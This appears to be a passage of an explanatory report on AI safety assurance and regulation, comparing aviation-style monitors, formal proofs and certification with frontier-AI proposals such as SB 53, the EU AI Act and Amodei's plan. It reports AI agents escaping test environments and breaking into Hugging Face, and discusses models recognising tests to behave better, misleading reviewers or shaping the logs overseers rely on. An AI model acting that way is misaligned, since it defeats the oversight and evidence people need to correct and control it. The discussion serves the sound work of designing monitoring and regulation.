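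Some learned components are much easier to check than a runway detector. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system, bases its advice to pilots on precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks can compress the data but introduce errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while ensuring that the data stay correct. This guarantee is possible because engineers can check the network's output against the precalculated data, whereas no complete set of right answers exists for pictures of runways.

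### A simple monitor around the learned part

When engineers can't verify the learned part of a system, they can add a simpler monitor and verify that instead. Suppose a neural network uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and the autopilot steers by that estimate. The monitor, written as conventional software, checks the aircraft's position by satellite navigation. If the aircraft strays too far, the monitor disconnects the network and makes the autopilot climb away for another attempt. The satellite position is accurate to 10 metres, which is too coarse for landing but good enough to catch a large error.

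The monitor has to act before the aircraft is in danger, so its limit must leave a margin:

margin = position error + sideways speed × (time to detect + time to recover)

If the aircraft drifts at up to 5 metres per second, the monitor needs one second to detect the problem and the aircraft needs six to stop drifting, the margin is

10 + 5 × (1 + 6) = 45 metres

If a building is 150 metres from the centreline, the monitor must intervene at 105 metres. In Adelard's terms, the safe region is where the aircraft will not hit anything, and the effective region is the conditions in which the network is known to work. The aircraft should use the network only within an operational envelope that lies inside both.

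This arrangement greatly reduces what engineers have to prove about the network. Suppose it makes a dangerous error in one landing in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those errors. The chance of an uncaught error is then

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

per landing. Engineers could test the first figure with some tens of thousands of landings, many of them in a simulator. The second depends on a small program they can understand completely, although Leveson and Thomas would object to assigning a probability to any software.

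Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, each with its own weakness:

| Monitor | In the runway example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: can the network handle these conditions? | Allows use only in daylight at approved airports | A clock cannot tell whether glare is hiding the runway markings |
| Health: does the network's internal state look normal? | Disconnects the network when its confidence score is low | The score comes from the network itself and is not a true probability |
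| Behaviour: is the result within safe limits? | Keeps the aircraft within 105 metres of the centreline | Catches only the dangers that the limits describe |

None of the three would detect a truck on the runway, because the aircraft could be perfectly centred, the light good and the network's confidence high. Only a monitor that can detect the truck would help, and it would probably be a second learned component with many of the same problems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard this as a central difficulty for self-driving cars and many other machines. They suggest layers of different monitors, with the simplest and best-verified ones outermost. The layers must not share a weakness. For example, the same glare would blind two cameras but not radar.

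A monitor also needs a safe fallback for the system. An aircraft can usually climb away, unless it is short of fuel or another aircraft is in the way. Many AI systems have no conventional backup, so the monitor has to hand over to a person, who may not have time to understand what has gone wrong.

The limits can be wrong too. A monitor that held MCAS to Boeing's maximum of 2.5 degrees per activation would have allowed the commands that brought down both 737 MAX aircraft. But very tight limits would cause needless interruptions and lose much of the benefit of using AI.

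### A model with no fixed job

Safety engineers normally assess a machine for the setting in which people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it must limit its force when it touches frail residents. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The paper also describes an electric car motor that manufacturers could fit in several arrangements, and reports that analysing every possible use was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

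*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the safety engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, decide what the system should do, identify the hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. In the last three, they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets its requirements, and combine everything into a safety argument. The developer of a general-purpose model struggles with the first five steps because it doesn't know where people will use the model. The sixth and seventh are difficult for any machine-learned system because nobody knows in enough detail how it works.

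One solution is to leave the first five steps to whoever builds a particular product. A hospital that uses a model to summarise medical records can name the hazards, such as a summary that omits an allergy, and build checks for them. A regulator could then approve the hospital's system as a whole while treating the model as an untrusted part. This could cover many uses, since companies can now use a general-purpose model for a narrow job instead of building a custom one. But it doesn't deal with dangers outside any approved product, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

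For those dangers, someone has to judge the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can do so with very high confidence, for these reasons:

1. A system that could do catastrophic harm must fail extremely rarely.
2. Testing cannot establish such a low rate, just as no practical amount of flying could for aircraft software.
3. The remaining confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design controls them.
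4. Developers produce a machine-learned model by training it, which leaves its inner workings opaque.
5. The model therefore cannot earn that confidence by itself, and safety has to rest mainly on simpler systems around it.

The fourth step could become false if researchers learned to explain models fully. Bloomfield and Rushby call the necessary understanding infeasible at present, which leaves open whether it will become feasible.

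Partial understanding could still be useful. A tool that interpreted some of a model's internal activity would be a kind of health monitor, and might reveal a problem that did not show in the model's answers. But it would have a version of the weakness Adelard identifies, because it would depend on the internal state of the system it was checking.

The natural objection to the third step is that regulators license pilots without understanding their brains, relying instead on examinations, supervised flying and a second pilot in the cockpit. But regulators have long experience of how people fail, and pilots are unlikely to all make the same odd mistake on the same day, whereas thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. The comparison with pilots works best where a model's errors would do limited harm, because testing and supervision may then be enough.

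### What a proof can establish

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program satisfies a written specification for every input the proof covers, while a test checks only one input at a time. Leveson and Thomas argue that this addresses the wrong problem, because in most software-related accidents the software did what its requirements said and the requirements were flawed. In the Tupolev accident in Moscow, it would not have helped the crew to prove that the thrust reversers always stayed locked until the switches in both landing gear legs detected weight.

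Bloomfield and Rushby have found no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its requirements, even though the industry uses very little formal proof.

Proofs are more useful for security, because some security requirements are easy to state. For example, a program must never crash with a memory error, a kind of error that attackers often exploit. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment partly through unknown software flaws, so proofs about the software that confines AI agents could be very valuable.

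Leveson and Thomas's point still holds, however. Engineers may prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but the program can still do the wrong thing. A proof about the conventional software around an AI model also proves nothing about the model itself. To prove that a general-purpose model is safe, someone would first have to define "safe" for every situation the model might encounter. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative, and note that one prominent version explicitly covers only three of their eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis.

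### How different is AI from an aircraft?

Developers replace AI models far more often than manufacturers replace aircraft. Adelard expects every change to a learned component to require extensive retesting, because the effects can appear anywhere. If testing takes six months and the developer releases a new model every three, each model will be obsolete before it is certified. Regulators regularly allow new strains in flu vaccines without requiring the full set of clinical trials again, which is reasonable because long experience shows what changing a strain does. An AI developer would need evidence that a small change in training has only small effects, and Adelard says nobody can currently predict this. A regulator could instead certify the limits and monitors around a model and let the model change inside them. This would work best with monitors that don't have to be tuned to a particular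 model.

AI also has little accident history, whereas aviation's rules draw on decades of crashes. Nuclear regulators had the same problem when they licensed the first power plants. With no serious accidents at such plants to study, they had to rely on analysis and wide safety margins. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for near misses in systems too dangerous to be allowed to fail, as aviation does with confidential reports. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind.

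Heavy use can provide evidence much faster than flying does. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day. Three days without a serious failure would be enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in a billion requests. But at that rate it could still fail once a day:

1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1

A low failure rate per request is therefore much less reassuring than the same rate per flight hour. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure and that future requests will resemble past ones.

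Misuse is a larger difference. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that trained operators run many critical systems, while anyone can use a chatbot. An attacker also chooses the inputs, so an average failure rate says little about the danger. Suppose a safeguard misses one in 10,000 harmful requests, and an attacker tries 10,000 independent variations. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

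An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. Adding safeguards helps only if they have different weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues suggest using conventional engineering's study of common failures to judge how strong a model's safeguards are.

Finance and nuclear power have to deal with attackers too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that financial institutions plan for a "design basis threat", a defined level of attack that a system must withstand. A regulator could do the same for AI, for example by requiring a model to resist a skilled team with a month and a set budget, which would give developers something definite to test. But a nuclear plant has a fence and a limited number of people inside it, whereas if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back.

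The hardest difference to address is that an AI system may influence the people and devices that control it. As Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report, an AI model might recognise a certification test and behave better during it, which an aircraft cannot do. A capable model could also mislead a reviewer, or help a company lobby against the rules that constrain it.

Regulators have faced this problem before, because companies and their staff also know when they are being watched. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Investigators uncovered the deception after researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Bank supervisors check what a bank tells them against outside records, and tax inspectors make surprise visits. AI evaluators can similarly check behaviour in real use and hide which tasks are tests.

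These methods depend on evidence that the inspected party does not control, which may become scarcer in AI. Developers already use models to write code and monitor other models. If a model also prepares the logs, reviews the code and summarises the results for the safety staff, a single flaw could affect both the system and the evidence about it. Fewer employees would also be able to notice and report a problem. Certifying such a system would require some evidence that the model cannot influence, such as logs it cannot alter and checks by people who do not rely on its summaries.

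## Who should regulate advanced AI, and with what powers?

Anyone who wants to check a developer's safety claims has to see its logs and unreleased models and talk to its staff. In the United States, outsiders can usually do this only if the developer lets them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that developers grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. The FAA, by contrast, can refuse to certify an aircraft whose design it has not seen.

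### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The maximum penalty for one violation is less than a millionth of that. SB 53 does not let California approve a model before release or make a company withdraw one.

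The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The duties took effect in August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board had enforcement priorities and recent incidents on its agenda by 17 September.

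Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official European standard, but not if it follows the code. The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write a standard for these models.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies published the first in October 2026.

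The US Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, and the national policy framework that the White House (2026) sent to Congress is only a proposal. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. This is a reasonable control structure for a company, but it puts no one above the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

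Yet the federal government has already stopped a model from operating. In June, its export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Technology executives complained that officials were deciding case by case, and some began to ask for a regulator with predictable rules.

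### An industry-funded body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Under his plan, developers would submit models for tests of dangerous capabilities up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

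Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing in July. Under that plan the new body would report to the SEC, while in the version Gadinis described in September it would report to a Treasury official. The administration had created neither body by December.

This would be a form of delegation, but unlike Boeing's delegates, the testers would not work for the company they were testing. They would still depend on the industry's money. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this dependence to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. It recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

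### A commission, or auditors without one

Sunstein (2026), a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission* for a new federal agency, preferably with five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, impose fines, write rules and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license developers. Representative Ro Khanna has urged a commission modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants. Congress has not created either commission.

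Gadinis proposes regulating AI without an agency. An independent board would write a safety standard, and auditors would check whether each developer met it. He says that California registered inspectors for AI in September, but that there is no written standard for them to apply.

His model is the accounting profession, which set up an international standards committee in 1973. For a quarter of a century the committee was essentially a club. In 2001 the board that writes the standards became independent. Its members gave up their ties to firms, worked full-time and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

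But by Gadinis's own account, the club changed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it did. Companies also follow accounting standards largely because governments require them to. This history is good evidence that independent experts can write the rules, but it suggests that the experts need a regulator's backing.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's bill

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants Congress to slow it down. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the plan's five parts:

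- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies or organisations they license would test models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
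- **A speed limit:** a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it could help develop its successors.
- **Pacing:** the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new model for such research. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for everyone. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

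The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A fixed waiting period avoids some of this problem of definition, because an inspector can check whether a company used a model before the period ended. But someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to need a waiting period.

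Anthropic's lobbying had been more cautious. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The November plan is stronger on licensing and blocking, but Amodei presents it as an early outline, and Congress would have to turn it into law.

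A draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of four leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

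None of these had become law by December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### The proposals as control loops

Leveson's four conditions for control suggest four questions about each arrangement: which constraint the regulator would enforce, what it could order, how it would know what was happening, and whether it could act in time.

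| Arrangement | Constraint | What it could order | Source of information | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Companies follow their own published frameworks | Fines, through a court | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Mostly after the event |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers assess and reduce serious risks | Restriction, withdrawal, fines | Documents, incident reports, its own tests | Yes, if officials already suspect the model |
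| White House accord (voluntary) | Company controls work as intended | Nothing | Auditors report to the company's board | Depends on the company |
| FINRA-style body | Models pass tests for dangerous capabilities | Eventually, no US release without review | Up to 30 days of testing | Before release, but not before internal use |
| Sunstein's commission | Rules it would write | Reports, fines, emergency orders, perhaps licences | Investigations, regular reports | Yes, if the reports reveal the danger |
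| Gadinis's board and auditors | A written standard | Nothing without a regulator's backing | Audits | Only if an audit comes first |
| Amodei's plan | Acceptable risk, and a limited pace | No release, training or internal use | Assessments, tests, evaluators inside the company | Before training and internal use |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | No imminent catastrophe | A block, if a court agrees | Unlicensed evaluators | Only when disaster is close |

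No government office could react fast enough to halt agents that are already doing harm, so the company has to be able to stop them itself. A regulator can require the company to have a working off switch, test the switch without warning, and block the release of its next model if the switch fails.

For slower decisions, such as whether to release a model, the burden of proof matters more than speed. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until it has convinced the FAA that the design is safe. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, a company could have released a model unless the government convinced a court that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models. Officials with the same uncertainty would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so the bill would have left a model in use when nobody knew whether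 it was safe.

A review before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Evaluators embedded at OpenAI would have had a better chance of stopping it. Some staff saw an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and the evaluators might have heard about it.

Access alone was not enough at Boeing, where some of the FAA's delegates knew of warning signs about MCAS but apparently did not tell the agency. Evaluators therefore also need a separate employer and a duty to report serious concerns to someone outside the company who can act on them.

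### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual argument is that large companies welcome rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

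Some people who want regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can drive companies to take more risks. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

Amodei also thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refuses to cooperate could put the public at risk. A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right, so each part is worth considering separately. An industry-wide limit on progress could preserve Anthropic's lead. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since it would have to do without the best research model. Embedded evaluators would not obviously favour any company. Congress could protect small companies by exempting them, much as California does by applying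 SB 53's main duties only to developers with large revenues.

Sacks preferred the White House accord because, he said, companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety under it. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an accord that relies on executives to act on such warnings needs someone outside the company to check that they do.

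### Fear of political control

A regulator might also serve the president. In June, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* removed most federal agencies' protection from presidential control. Gadinis concludes that any new AI agency would answer to the White House, and he proposes his board of experts to avoid this. Sunstein suggests a president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for good cause, but he admits nobody could enforce the promise.

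This is a serious objection to giving an agency wide discretion, but politics can influence decisions without an agency too. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic's models, without any AI regulator. A commission that had to follow written standards, publish its reasons and face judicial review would leave a president less room for arbitrary decisions than there is now. Amodei also wants any power to block models to be exercised through a defined procedure.

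A president could still dismiss commissioners who blocked a favoured company's model. Congress could make this more embarrassing by having a separate body run the tests and publish as much of the results as security allows, so that officials would have to disregard the evidence openly.

### Innovation and China

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Sacks called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. A safety rule that slows only American companies could allow developers who do not follow it to take the lead.

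How much a rule slows them depends on where the delay falls. A 30-day review makes each model up to a month late, but the developer can work on the next one in the meantime, so the pace need not fall. A wait before a model may help build its successor is more costly. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and relies on each one to develop the next. A 90-day wait would then stretch the cycle to about nine months:

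6 + 3 = 9 months, or a third fewer models per year

The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep using older models. But a lead of a few months might disappear after two or three cycles if Chinese companies did not slow down too.

Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). His earlier plan also called for coordination with China on safety. This approach is coherent, but it makes the case for slowing down depend on those other measures. Judging by Kimi K3, existing controls do not seem to have kept Chinese developers far behind.

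### Are the existing regulators enough?

Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation and considers the chance of an AI catastrophe fairly low, would by default apply each industry's existing laws. The FAA could deal with AI in cockpits, and medical regulators with AI in hospitals. These regulators already know the hazards of those settings, which a new agency would have to learn.

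The weakness of this approach is that some dangers arise before a model is used in any industry. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of a product, and no sector regulator was responsible for the test. Lorica accepts much of this criticism. He would support requiring developers to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents, report serious incidents involving internal models and reassess their security regularly. He also likes the idea of giving independent evaluators access to internal models.

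He still disagrees with Amodei, mostly about limits on development. For testing, he prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards. He is also interested in mandatory insurance, but doubts that insurers could price the risks with so little historical data.

### Accident investigators for AI

Better records of accidents and near misses would help insurers as well as engineers. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) argues that AI needs professional accident investigators, and he contrasts them with the Blade Runners of the film, who hunt down and destroy rogue androids. An organisation can respond to an AI failure in a similar way, by looking for the faulty machine or employee, judging it against a rule, punishing or removing it, and keeping the process secret.

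Air crash investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers" because they pick through wreckage, examine the whole system, including its regulators, and try to learn from the accident without assigning blame. They ask why people's actions made sense in the circumstances, much as analysts using CAST do. They also involve everyone concerned but keep control of their findings.

OpenAI needed to withdraw the model that had driven the attack on Hugging Face, but an investigator would also have to interview the staff who were on call. METR has asked for this kind of access but has no legal right to it.

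The NTSB has already investigated crashes involving self-driving cars, with mixed results. Macrae notes that Tesla did not acknowledge the NTSB's recommendations after a fatal crash involving one of its cars in 2016. Uber promised to build a safety management system after its test car killed a pedestrian, though the timetable was long. In aviation, the FAA can turn the NTSB's recommendations into binding orders. An investigator for AI would need a regulator with similar powers, or companies could ignore its recommendations.

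### What companies have to report

California's reporting duty is narrow. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident mostly means one that has caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. It is therefore doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if it did, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its tests to the intrusion.

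The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The White House has set up an incident hotline with China, according to Amodei. Beyond these measures, the public relies largely on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, Mascellino writes, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

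Aviation's confidential reporting systems cover the close calls that such definitions leave out. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes an equivalent system for AI, with a shared way of classifying root causes so that researchers can compare incidents at different companies. Neither California's law nor the EU's creates one. Developers may resist because a report could reveal a security weakness or a trade secret. NASA removes names before it shares pilots' reports. An AI body would often have to remove technical details too, but it could send those details privately to other developers with the same weakness.

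The Council on Foreign Relations warns that any body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's biggest targets for espionage. A reporting scheme would need less information, but what it collected would still be valuable to spies, so it would need strong security.

Investigators also need the evidence to be preserved. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service in July, several days before the attack on Hugging Face, it erased the agents' message board. A rule requiring developers to preserve logs and agents' messages after a serious incident, before making any repairs that can safely wait, would serve some of the same purposes as flight recorders on aircraft.
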